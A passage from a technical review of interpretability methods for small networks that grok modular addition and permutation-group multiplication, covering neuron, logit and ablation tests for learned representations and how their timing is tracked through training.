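In C113, every transformer run has a ρ(ab) fraction of at least 16.1%, well above the highest fraction among the networks without attention. A likely reason is that attention performs a multiplication before the MLP.

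Nanda and colleagues worked out how this happens in their main transformer. Each attention head carries a vector V(a) from the first input with weight A, and V(b) from the second with weight 1 − A. The weight A depends on both inputs and is close to ½ + g(a) − g(b), where g is a wave at one frequency. The head therefore delivers

½[V(a) + V(b)] + [g(a) − g(b)] × [V(a) − V(b)].

The second part contains the products g(a)V(b) and g(b)V(a). If V is a wave at the same frequency as g, these are the products the algorithm requires. The approximation for A explains between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance of the weights in the four heads.

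The two multiplying heads use frequencies 35 and 52. The other two heads both have weights that vary at frequency 42, but with opposite signs. These two heads carry nearly identical vectors, so their product terms cancel and leave V(a) + V(b), which contains all five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suggest that these heads exist to enlarge the embeddings, which weight decay keeps small. Attention in this network therefore supplies products for only two of the five key frequencies, and the MLP neurons have to produce the products for the other three.

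The other groups complicate this explanation, because in the table the ρ(ab) fraction is clearly higher with attention only for the two cyclic groups. The averages for S5 are not quite comparable, since two of its transformers learned a different four-dimensional representation. In the runs where both architectures learned the sign and standard representations, the fraction was 12.4% to 12.5% with attention and 12.7% to 13.0% without, so attention gave no advantage.

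The formula for the heads suggests a reason, although neither paper tests it. Swapping a and b leaves the product terms unchanged. That suits addition, where order doesn't matter, but for permutations ρ(ab) generally differs from ρ(ba). As long as the attention weights keep this simple form, the heads can supply only the part of ρ(ab) that is the same in either order, and the MLP neurons have to compute the part that depends on order.

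## Deciding whether a representation has been learned

A neuron cluster shows that a representation is present in a network, but not that the network uses it to produce answers. Chughtai and colleagues require at minimum that the neurons carry ρ(ab), so a network whose neurons carry only ρ(a) and ρ(b) has not learned ρ. A single neuron can meet this requirement almost by chance, so a firm conclusion also requires testing the output weights, the logits and the effect of removing parts of the network.

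### Why the neurons must carry ρ(ab)

The MLP is the last place where the network can multiply, because each logit is just a weighted sum of MLP activations. The algorithm's score for an answer c is the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(ab). The logits can have a component along those entries only if at least one activation does.

A network with no product terms would do no better than guessing. Its logit for c would have the form F_c(a) + G_c(b), a function of a plus a function of b. With a fixed, ab takes every value once as b varies, so the average of F_ab(a) over b equals the average of F_c(a) over all candidates c. The same is true of G with b fixed. Averaged over the whole table, the right answer's logit therefore equals the average logit of all candidates. By Jensen's inequality, the loss over the whole table is then at least that of uniform guessing,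 which is ln 120 = 4.79 for S5 and ln 113 = 4.73 for C113.

He and colleagues took their trained network for addition modulo 23 and replaced the ReLU with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy fell from 100% to 4.1%, close to the 1 in 23 expected from guessing, when the replacement was f(x) = x, which does no multiplication. It stayed at 100% with |x|, x² or x⁴.

The most informative replacement was x³, which gave 3.6%. This function multiplies its inputs, but (cos u + cos v)³ expands into waves in u, v, 3u, 3v, 2u ± v and u ± 2v, and not u + v. The network needs the specific product that depends on a + b.

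### A low bar for single neurons

A ReLU neuron that receives equal cosines from a and b has 10.9% of its variance in their sum, regardless of the output weights. The share falls to 6.0% when one cosine is half the size of the other, 1.9% when it is a quarter and 0.3% when it is a tenth.

A network can therefore contain ρ(a) and ρ(b) without ρ(ab) if some neurons respond to a and others to b. It can also do so if its neurons are active on every input, because a ReLU that never clips is linear and adds the contributions from a and b without multiplying them. A neuron might also receive frequency 14 from a and frequency 35 from b, in which case the main product terms in its output would not belong to ρ(ab) at either frequency. The rule excludes all these arrangements. But if a neuron receives the same frequency from both inputs at similar strength, and its ReLU clips, its output must contain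 some ρ(ab).

The size of the share is also a poor guide to the neuron's weights. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97. The networks' input weights followed near-binary square waves, unlike the smooth cosines that He and colleagues found. A neuron fed by two square waves works like a sign neuron, switching on only when both waves are high. The sum term at the neuron's own frequency makes up a calculated 11.0% of its variance, almost the same as for cosines.

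### What the output weights read

A harder test starts from the neuron-logit map. In the modular-addition transformer, the rank of this matrix could be as high as 113. Nanda and colleagues found that a matrix of rank 10 reproduces it almost exactly:

W(c) ≈ Σₖ [cos(wₖc) uₖ + sin(wₖc) vₖ].

Here W(c) is the row of neuron weights for answer c, k runs over the five key frequencies, and uₖ and vₖ are fixed lists of 512 weights, one per neuron. The remainder has a norm below 0.55% of the whole. Only ten weighted sums of the activations therefore have much influence on the logits, and each can be compared with the function expected from the algorithm. For each sum, a single function of a + b explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.

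This result is much harder to produce by accident. In a single cosine neuron, the unwanted function of a − b is as large as the function of a + b, but in the ten sums it nearly vanishes. It is largest in the cosine sum for frequency 52, whose main terms are 60.5 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 65.5 sin(wa)sin(wb). This equals 63.0 cos(w(a+b)) − 2.5 cos(w(a−b)), so the a − b term accounts for only 0.16% of the sum's variance. The neurons' weights have to be coordinated across the layer to cancel the a − b terms this completely.

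The embedding alone is not enough to decide whether a representation has been learned. In the same transformer, the embedding has substantial components at six frequencies but the neuron-logit map uses only five, so counting frequencies in the embedding would give one representation too many.

However, the sixth frequency is probably not an inert leftover. At this network's learning rate and weight decay, a component that received no other updates would shrink by 0.1% per epoch, or about 22,000-fold over 10,000 epochs, so something in training must have sustained this frequency. It may have a minor function that the read-out test misses, but Nanda and colleagues do not identify one.

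The test also works on a quite different architecture. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time and updates a single internal state, on addition modulo 113. The final weight matrix needed 12 dimensions for perfect accuracy, two for each of six frequencies. Along those directions, the network's final state matched functions of a + b with relative errors of at most 1.7%. In further runs trained on 30% to 70% of the addition table, the network used six to eight frequencies, and the rank was always twice the number of frequencies.

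Swaroop checked the read-out one neuron at a time. If a neuron receives waves with phases φ and ψ from the two inputs, its sum term has phase φ + ψ, so its output weights should have that phase. In every neuron with clearly periodic weights, both inputs and the output had the same dominant frequency. Across these neurons, the predicted and measured output phases had a correlation of 0.9986.

Yet this relation can hold in a network that gets unseen pairs wrong. Swaroop also trained networks after replacing 30% of the training labels with random wrong ones. Their accuracy on unseen pairs was 0.40%, below the 1% expected from guessing, but their periodic neurons still followed the phase relation, with a correlation of at least 0.996. Replacing each neuron's input weights with a clean square wave and its output weights with a clean cosine, at the frequency and phases measured from the network,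 raised the accuracy to 95.8%. The same replacement applied to random weights gave only chance accuracy. The trained networks contained a usable addition circuit, but other parts of their weights overrode its effect on the output. Whether such a representation counts as learned depends on whether "learned" describes the circuit or the network's answers.

### Matching the logits to characters

Logit similarity tests the final step using only the network's outputs. An S5 network produces a 120 × 120 × 120 array of logits, one for each combination of a, b and c. Chughtai and colleagues subtract the mean logit for each input pair, flatten the array into a list and compute its correlation with the matching list of characters χ(abc⁻¹).

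In the main S5 network, the correlation between the logits and a representation's character is 0.509 for the sign representation, 0.767 for the standard representation and zero for the other four nontrivial ones. Characters of different irreducible representations are orthogonal, so the squared correlations can be added, and the two characters together explain 84.8% of the variance of the logits.

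Chughtai and colleagues call a representation "key" if its logit similarity exceeds 0.005, which corresponds to 0.0025% of the variance. Independent random logits would typically give a correlation of about 0.0008 for S5, so the cutoff is well above noise for that group. For A5, which has only 60 elements, they would typically give about 0.002, so the cutoff is little more than twice the noise.

Random noise is also too weak a baseline. A lookup table that gives the right answer a logit of 1 and every other answer 0 multiplies no matrices, but it still scores above zero on logit similarity, because a function that is 1 at the identity and 0 everywhere else is a weighted sum of all the group's characters. For S5, the table's logit similarity with a representation of dimension d is d/√119, or 0.09 for the sign representation, 0.37 for the standard one and 0.55 for the six-dimensional one. A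 table that covered only the 40% of pairs used in training would still score 0.06 for the sign representation.

Under the 0.005 rule, both tables would count as having learned every representation. The trained network differs from them in that four of its values are zero, so the best evidence is how few characters its logits match.

A low cutoff can also count by-products as learned representations. Chughtai and colleagues list 10 to 15 key frequencies for each C113 network without attention, but some of these may only be waves at twice the frequency of neurons at other key frequencies. The C113 transformers have only three or four key frequencies each, and none is double another.

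The key characters explain 93% to 99% of the logits' variance across the 16 runs on cyclic groups, but only 25% to 85% across the 40 runs on the other five groups. The highest value in those 40 runs comes from an S5 network with the same key representations and the same value, 84.8%, as the main network. The main network is therefore an unusually favourable example.

Chughtai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to imperfect multiplication by ReLUs, which leaves terms that the output weights cannot fully separate from ρ(ab). Some shortfall is compatible with a correct algorithm. A proof by He and colleagues shows that idealised squaring neurons, spread evenly over all frequencies and phases, produce a peak at c = a + b and two peaks half as high at c = 2a and c = 2b. Such a network always answers correctly, but the characters explain only about two thirds of the variance in its logits.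 The calculation covers only addition, so it does not show that the larger gaps for other groups are equally harmless.

### Recovering the matrices

If the neurons contain ρ(ab), a change of coordinates should turn their activations into the matrices. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the standard matrices in the main S5 network with an error below 10⁻⁸, and they also recovered the sign matrices exactly. They could not recover matrices for representations that the network had not learned, which is a useful control. The small error for the standard matrices shows that no entry is missing, but not how strong the signal is.

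The output weights provide separate evidence. Chughtai and colleagues rewrote the neuron-logit map in matching coordinates, with entries of ρ(ab) on one side and entries of ρ(c⁻¹) on the other. The resulting table was sparse, and its nonzero weights were nearly equal and fell in the pattern needed to compute the trace of a product of two 4 × 4 matrices. The method does not guarantee this pattern, because projecting the activations does not determine the output weights.

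Even so, a network may contain enough information to reconstruct a matrix without computing with it as a matrix. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) makes this objection and argues that most of the evidence from S5 also fits a different circuit.

### Cutoffs and candidate functions

Several of these tests have a yes-or-no result that depends on a conventional cutoff. The exact cutoff matters least when the measurements fall into two well-separated groups, as they did for Swaroop's periodicity score, which divides a neuron's largest Fourier component by its average component. Random weights score about 2 to 3. Most trained neurons scored above 7.5 and the rest below 5. Moving the cutoff anywhere between 6 and 9 left the groups nearly unchanged. When Swaroop switched off the neurons below the cutoff, the choice of cutoff affected accuracy by no more than 0.001.

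The choice of candidate functions can matter far more than the cutoff. Earlier studies of multiplication had found that networks used all frequencies, which suggested a less orderly method than the one for addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a transformer with Nanda and colleagues' settings to multiply the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113, and traced that finding to the use of waves suited to addition as candidate functions.

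Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo 112. For example, 3 has exponent 1, 9 has exponent 2, and their product 27 has exponent 3. The relevant waves are therefore functions of the exponent. The verdict on the same trained network depends entirely on this choice:

| Measurement | Waves in the number itself | Waves in its exponent |
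|---|---|---|
| Neurons with over 85% at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of the best frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| Key frequencies in the embedding | none | 2, 8, 47 and 56 |

Nguyen counted a frequency as key if its norm was more than five times the median, which is also a convention. A different cutoff would not have singled out key frequencies in the first column, because the spectrum there is almost flat. A negative result therefore applies only to the representations that the researcher tried. Nguyen found the same mechanism in about 80% of runs from other random starting points, so the remaining 20% or so may work differently.

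A representation can also be important to a network's answers while accounting for little of the variance in its activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network trained to report an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance in its activations, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which needed at least four directions. Similarly, in the standard neurons in S5, the ρ(a) and ρ(b) terms make up 77% of the variance and the ρ(ab) terms only 11%, but the answers depend on the ρ(ab) terms.

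### Removing and keeping components

The evidence for that last claim comes from ablation. A component is necessary if removing it damages performance, and sufficient if the network still performs well with everything else removed. Both terms describe one trained network with its other weights fixed. For example, the standard representation is necessary in Chughtai and colleagues' main S5 network, but two of their S5 transformers solve the task without it.

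The main results for the finished networks are as follows:

| Network and change | Loss |
|---|---|
| **S5, no change** | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Remove the standard ρ(ab) terms from the neurons | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign ρ(ab) terms from the neurons | 0.0009 |
| Remove the ρ(a) and ρ(b) terms from the neurons | no change |
| Replace the neurons' ρ(ab) signals with exact matrix entries | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the 17 output directions of the key representations | 4.80 |
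| Uniform guessing | 4.79 |
| **Transformer on C113, no change** | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies' functions of a + b in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten read-out directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten read-out directions | 5.27 |
| Uniform guessing | 4.73 |

Without the standard ρ(ab) terms, the S5 network has a loss of 7.55, much worse than guessing. The sign terms remain and could in principle narrow the answer to 60 candidates, for a loss of ln 60 = 4.09. The higher loss means that the remaining terms push the network towards confident wrong answers. In the intact network, the standard ρ(ab) signal overrides the remaining terms.

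Removing the sign terms multiplies the loss by nearly 400, to 0.0009, which still corresponds to a probability of about 99.9% for the right answer. The standard representation is faithful, so it can identify the answer on its own. Its character is 4 for the right answer and 2 for the closest wrong answers, the ten permutations that differ from the right one by a single swap. A single swap reverses the sign, so the sign representation lowers the scores of those ten and widens the standard representation's smallest margin.

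The sign is therefore necessary for the network's very low loss but not for its accuracy. A claim that a component is necessary needs to specify whether it is necessary for low loss or for accuracy.

#### When components back each other up

Redundancy makes it harder to judge whether a particular component is necessary. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raises the loss significantly, and concluded that all five are necessary. However, when Balcells removed the neuron clusters one at a time, the loss never exceeded 0.0244, so no single cluster was essential for good performance.

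Rangamani's recurrent network shows how misleading single removals can be. Removing any one of its six frequencies from the final weight matrix left accuracy between 99.4% and 100%. Removing them cumulatively gave a very different picture:

| Frequencies removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 47 | 100% |
| 47, 29 | 100% |
| 47, 29, 54 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6, 15 | 6.2% |
| all six | 0.885% (chance) |

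Judged one at a time, none of the six frequencies is necessary for high accuracy. As a group they are indispensable.

The backup is possible because 113 is prime, so every frequency gives a faithful representation and can in principle identify the answer alone. Nguyen's multiplication network works with exponents modulo 112, which is not prime. Only one of its four key frequencies, 47, shares no factor with 112. The other three give the same score to an answer c and to 113 − c, whose exponents differ by 56. If the network's logits have the form Nguyen describes, removing frequency 47 would tie every right answer with a wrong one and limit accuracy to about 50%.

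#### When keeping a component improves it

Keeping only the functions of a + b in the transformer's neurons lowers the loss by 77%. This is evidence that, as the algorithm implies, everything else in the neurons is unnecessary. The improvement has little practical effect, since the unmodified network already gives the right answer a probability of about 0.9999998.

Besides deleting terms, the operation uses the researcher's knowledge of which pairs share a sum, since it keeps only functions of a + b. If it kept every frequency, it would be equivalent to averaging each neuron's activation over the 113 pairs with the same sum, which would largely cancel errors that vary from pair to pair. A signal too weak to determine the answers in the original network could therefore determine them after averaging.

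The concern is real: in Swaroop's experiments with corrupted labels, a clean-up raised one network's accuracy from 0.40% to 95.8%, although it changed weights instead of activations. Good performance after such a clean-up shows that a usable signal exists. To determine whether the original network relies on that signal, researchers need removal tests and the unmodified network's accuracy. The same caution applies when they use keeping and removing to compute restricted and excluded loss during training.

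### Simplified networks and untested inputs

Each ablation compares the original network with a simplified version of it. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed that a simplified version can match the original on familiar inputs but diverge from it on unfamiliar ones. The paper cites Chughtai and colleagues' work as an example of interpreting a network by simplifying it.

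Their main experiments used small transformers trained to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They reduced the vectors that determine attention in the second layer to their few strongest dimensions. Four dimensions were enough for nearly 100% agreement with the original network on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly, the simplified version often gave different answers.

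Relying on a simplified network can also lead someone to overestimate how well the original generalises. When Friedman and colleagues made the attention select a single position instead of spreading over several, the simplified network did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training.

A similar gap appeared in networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. For words that had appeared earlier in the same function, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original network to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other programming languages. These experiments simplified one component at a time in fairly small networks, so they do not show how large the gap would be for a whole circuit.

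Researchers have a strong reply to this objection for group tasks, because they can test every possible input. The tables are small enough for a computer to run a network on every pair quickly. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used this method to establish the exact accuracy of 100 networks trained on S5. If a simplified network agrees with the original on the whole table, there is no untested pair on which they could differ.

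The reply settles whether the two networks give the same answers, but not whether they use the same mechanism, since different mechanisms can produce the same table of answers. The simplified networks' logits also differ from the originals', since their loss is 77% lower. An average loss can hide large changes on a few pairs, so the comparison has to include individual answers. The check covers only the network that the researcher ran, so a second network trained from another random starting point, or an earlier checkpoint of the same network, needs its own test.

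### What each criterion establishes

The criteria fail in different circumstances, so a representation that meets all of them is much better supported than one that meets any single criterion:

| Criterion | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The embeddings contain ρ(a) and ρ(b) well above chance | Embeddings without this structure | Whether later layers use it, as with the sixth frequency |
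| The neurons contain ρ(ab) | A network that only adds functions of a and b, or handles them in separate neurons | Whether the output uses ρ(ab) or it is a by-product of ReLU |
| The output weights read ρ(ab) and little else | A product that the neurons compute but the logits ignore | Whether the signal is strong enough to determine the answers |
| The logits match a few characters and have no similarity with the rest | A plain lookup table, which matches every character | How the network computes the characters, and what the unexplained part of the logits does |
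| The matrices ρ(ab) are recoverable from the activations | Missing matrix entries | How strong the signal is, and whether the network computes with matrices |
| Removing ρ(ab) harms performance | A component with no effect on the answers | Which mechanism produced it; if removal does no harm, another representation may be compensating |
| Keeping only ρ(ab) preserves performance | Dependence on the deleted terms | Whether the original network relied on the signal or the ablation strengthened it |

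## Tracking representations through training and comparing their timing

Each of these tests examines one saved copy of a network. Repeating them on every checkpoint of a training run also shows when each representation appeared and whether it appeared in every part of the network at the same time. Chughtai and colleagues count simultaneous appearance as evidence for their algorithm.

### One curve per representation

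The tables of candidate functions depend only on the group, so a researcher can compute them once and apply them to every checkpoint. Each candidate representation gets seven curves: its share of the left embedding, the right embedding and the output weights; the shares of its ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab) terms in the neurons; and its logit similarity. For the six nontrivial representations of S5, this gives 42 curves. It is best to compute the neuron shares over the whole layer, because the final network's neuron clusters may not exist early in training.

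In the embeddings, the shares of all the representations add up to 100%, because together they fill every available dimension. One representation's share can therefore rise just because the weights in the others shrink. For example, if weight decay removes memorised material from an embedding and leaves the standard representation unchanged, the standard representation's share still rises. Plotting each representation's sum of squared weights next to its share shows whether the representation itself has grown.

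### When has a curve risen?

To compare the timing of two curves, a researcher needs a rule for the moment when each one rises. This choice can create a lag where none exists. Suppose that the standard representation's share of an S5 embedding climbs in a straight line from its chance level of 13.3% to its final 93.0%, and that its ρ(ab) share in the standard neurons climbs from 0.1% to 11.3%. Both start at epoch 40,000 and finish at epoch 60,000. The endpoints are realistic, but the straight lines are invented for the example. Four plausible rules give four different lags:

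| Definition of onset | Embedding | ρ(ab) in neurons | Apparent lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reaches 10% | before training | 57,700 | over 57,000 epochs |
| Share is 5 points above its baseline | 41,300 | 48,900 | 7,700 epochs |
| Share reaches half its final value | 48,300 | 49,900 | 1,600 epochs |
| Share is halfway from baseline to final value | 50,000 | 50,000 | none |

The last rule is the safest for comparing layers, but it requires a finished run and marks the middle of the rise instead of its start. Other rules mark the end of the rise. For example, *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) measures the delay in grokking from when a network comes within 5% of its best training accuracy to when it comes within 5% of its best test accuracy, in epochs.

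Even the last rule can produce a false lag, because the ρ(ab) share does not grow in proportion to the embedding share. The cosine neuron's ρ(ab) share is 10.9% when its input contains only one frequency. If that frequency supplies half of the input's variance and unrelated Gaussian noise supplies the rest, the ρ(ab) share is about 2%. It reaches half of its final value only when the frequency supplies about 77% of the variance. If the embedding share rose steadily from 0% to 100% over 20,000 epochs, the ρ(ab) share would pass its halfway point more than 5,000 epochs after the embedding share did, even though the neuron responds instantly to its input.

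Checkpoint spacing also limits the comparison, because the true gap between two onsets can differ from the observed gap by almost the whole spacing in either direction. With a checkpoint every 1,000 epochs, onsets at epochs 49,990 and 50,010 are first detected at 50,000 and 51,000, so a gap of 20 epochs looks like 1,000. Onsets at 50,010 and 50,990 are both first detected at 51,000, so a gap of 980 epochs looks like zero.

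Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, put these choices to a direct test. The experiment used 20 two-layer transformers for multiplication modulo each of 59, 97 and 113, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. For each neuron in the first MLP layer, Sivasankar averaged the activation over all pairs with the same answer, which cancels the ρ(a) and ρ(b) terms, and found the representation that was strongest in the result. If m is the largest share of neurons that agree on one representation and R is the number of candidates, the score is

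(m − 1/R) / (1 − 1/R),

which is 1 when all the neurons agree. Onset was the first checkpoint with a score of at least 0.5, provided that the score stayed there for 500 steps.

Sivasankar calculated the score in two ways from the same activations, using waves either in the exponents, which suit multiplication, or in the numbers themselves. The exponent score reached the threshold first in 59 of the 60 networks, but it also started closer to it. Modulo 97, the 95th percentile for untrained networks was 0.24 with exponents and 0.05 with the numbers, so the exponent score had to rise by 0.26 and the other by 0.45. When Sivasankar required equal rises instead, the lead shrank, but the exponent score still came first in at least 16 of the 20 networks for each modulus.

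For another group, the 32 symmetries of a regular 16-sided polygon, the score based on the group's own representations beat one based on random orderings of the elements in 18 of 19 networks. But in the same check, with equal rises, the difference was no longer significant.

The baseline should come from untrained networks, whose 95th percentile for S5 was 0.40, compared with 0.08 for random numbers. The method should also require a score to stay above the threshold after crossing it. Modulo 59, the score based on the numbers themselves crossed the threshold before grokking in 9 of 20 networks, but it stayed above the threshold from then on in only one of them.

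### The S5 run

In Chughtai and colleagues' main S5 network, the logits began to match the character of the sign representation near epoch 250 and that of the standard representation near epoch 50,000. The other four nontrivial representations contributed nothing to the final logits. According to the paper, the curves for both embeddings and the output weights rose suddenly at approximately the same time, and the ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab) curves had the same timing.

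Chughtai and colleagues made this comparison by eye. They did not give a rule for identifying onset, report the onset epoch for each layer, or estimate the lag. Their plots rule out a lag of tens of thousands of epochs between the layers, but a lag of a few hundred epochs near epoch 50,000 would be easy to miss.

The gap between the two representations is much larger and would remain under any reasonable definition of onset. The sign needs only four neurons, so its early appearance is unsurprising. The sign alone cannot identify an answer, which is why the network still failed on unseen pairs for tens of thousands of epochs after learning it.

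### What simultaneous appearance proves

If the network uses this algorithm, a representation should appear in the embeddings, MLP neurons and output weights at about the same time. Output weights containing ρ(c⁻¹) are useless without neurons that carry ρ(ab), and those neurons need ρ(a) and ρ(b) from the embeddings. However, this shared timing supports the algorithm only to the extent that we would expect different timing under rival explanations.

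In this network, most of the agreement in timing is automatic. The embedding curves describe the merged weights u(a) and v(b), which are the inputs to each neuron. Once both inputs carry the same representation at similar strength, a ReLU that clips has to produce ρ(ab) at the same checkpoint. The ρ(a) and ρ(b) curves are even less independent of the embedding curves, because a ReLU's output always includes half of its input as a linear term.

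Only the output weights provide a real comparison, because arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee that they contain the representation found in the neurons. The evidence from them is still modest. Training adjusts every layer to reduce the same loss, and each layer's gradient depends on the other layers' weights, so layers can be expected to change together under many algorithms. A circuit based on cosets, the main rival explanation for S5, could produce the same curves.

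The observed timing is less informative than a long delay would have been. If ρ(a) and ρ(b) had filled the embeddings for 30,000 epochs while the neurons carried no ρ(ab), the network would have been using those embeddings for something other than matrix multiplication. The observed curves rule this out, but they cannot distinguish between algorithms that build on the same representations.

#### Lead and lag in later work

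Since 2025, several studies have looked at the timing of different layers, but none repeats the S5 comparison with a measured lag for each representation. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* reports that in networks trained on modular addition, the input and output weights of many neurons concentrate at matching frequencies around when grokking begins.

*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) finds a similar coincidence in timing without specifying any frequencies. It uses persistent homology, a method for detecting loops in a cloud of points. In networks trained on arithmetic modulo 197, the strength of the most prominent loop in the embedding rose at grokking from about 0.08 to between 0.29 and 0.35. In the third hidden layer, it rose to between 0.4 and 0.5.

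*Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) dates the change in the embeddings much earlier. It found patterns in the similarities between embedding vectors that were absent during memorisation but visible long before grokking. The two results need not conflict, because these patterns can develop well before the points form a clean loop. Together, the results show that the date assigned to a layer's change depends on the measure used.

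*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that layers act at different times. It presents an exact formula that divides a trained network's predictions into contributions from each training step, weight and training example, and applies it to a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. This network fitted its training pairs by about step 800 and reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs at step 1,939. Updates to the output layer contributed most during memorisation, and the contributions of attention and the MLP peaked next. The embedding started to matter only after memorisation, and its contribution was still rising slightly at the end of training, when those of all the other layers were falling.

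This sequence does not contradict the S5 curves, because Eichin and colleagues measured how much each layer's updates changed the predictions, not how much of ρ each layer contained. The two quantities can differ, since an output layer that is memorising training pairs has a large effect on the predictions but may contain no clean representation.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, reached a compatible result with a different method. For modular addition and S5, they tested whether updates to the output weights favoured the training pairs over unseen ones. In their S5 network without attention, this bias peaked at about the time training accuracy reached 100% and faded as grokking finished. The bias was much smaller in comparison networks that generalised without a delay.

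Besides comparing timing, Eichin and colleagues moved layers between networks. They put the attention layer and the first MLP matrix of the fully trained transformer into a network whose other weights were random, then trained it. The new network generalised within 200 steps and skipped the usual memorisation stage. The same layers taken from step 1,539, before training was complete, also led to rapid generalisation, though final accuracy was slightly lower. This is stronger evidence than two curves rising together, because it shows that the middle layers already contained what the outer layers needed.

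### The order of learning

The main S5 run learned the sign representation first and the standard representation much later, but other runs differed. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5 from different random starting points. The sign representation appeared early in all or nearly all of them. The sign and standard representations were the most common. The two five-dimensional representations and the product of standard and sign were less common, and no network learned the six-dimensional one.

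Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn representations in order of dimension. Networks tended to do this, but not strictly, and those that ended with the same representations sometimes learned them in different sequences. Dimension also doesn't explain why networks learned the standard representation more often than its product with the sign representation, since both have four dimensions. The product even performs better for the same total weight.

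The published curves are averages over these 50 runs, which can make learning look more gradual than it is. If each network learned the standard representation suddenly, but at a different epoch, the average would still rise smoothly. The epoch at which each representation appears in each run would show how much the order of learning varies.

One of the other runs grokked twice. Its test loss first fell as weight decay removed the memorised answers and left a working circuit for the standard representation. The loss then levelled off while the network learned one of the five-dimensional representations, around epoch 100,000. It fell again afterwards. The network could already solve the task before this second drop, so a first escape from memorisation cannot explain it.

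Representations can also disappear during training. Chughtai and colleagues repeated the S5 experiment using networks with between 32 and 256 neurons. The networks consistently learned the sign representation early, even those that never generalised. Some of the small networks that did generalise lost it late in training, apparently to make room for a higher-dimensional representation. Analysing only the finished networks would not show that they had ever learned the sign representation.

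### Restricted and excluded loss

The curves show when a representation is present. To find out when a network starts to depend on it, Nanda and colleagues turned their ablations into two measures that they could compute at every checkpoint:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key representations' terms remain. It falls when those terms become good enough to give the right answers.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when those terms are gone and everything else remains. It rises when the network stops relying on memorised answers.

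Excluded loss uses only training pairs because the network has memorised answers only for those pairs. It also relies on the memorised material being spread over many frequencies, so that deleting five frequencies barely affects it.

The two founding papers apply the filter in different places. For restricted loss, Nanda and colleagues filter the logits, writing them as a sum of waves in a and b and keeping only the constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues filter the MLP activations, keeping the 17 dimensions of ρ(ab) for the sign and standard representations, and pass the result through that checkpoint's output weights. Any noise left in those weights therefore still affects their restricted loss. Curves from the two papers cannot be compared directly.

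Where the filter is applied may matter even at the end of training. In the S5 networks without attention, Chughtai and colleagues' restricted loss averaged 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, compared with a test loss of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. In their C113 networks without attention, it averaged 0.0069, about 400 times the test loss, and in the transformers for C118 it averaged 0.26, compared with a test loss of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. These are averages over four runs, so one run with a high loss could dominate them. Still, a falling restricted loss is easier to interpret if it ends close to the intact network's loss.

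Restricted loss may also fall too early, because filtering can strengthen a weak signal. Excluded loss is needed as a check because it rises only when the answers on the training pairs start to depend on the deleted terms.

#### Sparsity without key frequencies

Nanda and colleagues' third measure does not require a choice of key frequencies. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, here measures how unequally a weight matrix is divided among the frequencies. For n sizes sorted from the smallest, x₁, to the largest, xₙ, it is

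G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σᵢ xᵢ).

The Gini coefficient is zero if every frequency has the same size. If five of 56 frequencies have the same size and the rest are zero, it is 1 − 5/56, or 0.91. Nanda and colleagues computed it for the embedding and the neuron-logit map. A researcher still has to choose the right waves, as the multiplication network showed.

### The three phases

Both papers use these measures to divide training into three phases:

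| Phase | Transformer on C113 | Network on S5 | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | epochs 0–1,400 | epochs 0–2,000 | Training and excluded loss fall; restricted and test loss stay high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | 2,200–87,000 | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall and the weights shrink; training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | 87,000–120,000 | Restricted loss keeps falling, test loss drops suddenly and the weights shrink sharply |

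On this account, the jump in accuracy comes after the network has built its algorithm. During circuit formation, the network contains both a general circuit and memorised answers. The memorised answers are harmless on the training pairs but add errors on unseen ones. The general circuit achieves the same training loss with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumps once enough of the memorisation is gone. In the S5 run, the standard representation appeared about 37,000 epochs before cleanup began.

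The measures do not all change at the same time. In the transformer, excluded loss started to rise at about epoch 1,400, while the Gini coefficient stayed fairly flat during memorisation and increased sharply only after epoch 9,400. A researcher who looked only at the Gini coefficient would place most of the change in the cleanup phase.

#### Does the circuit form after memorisation?

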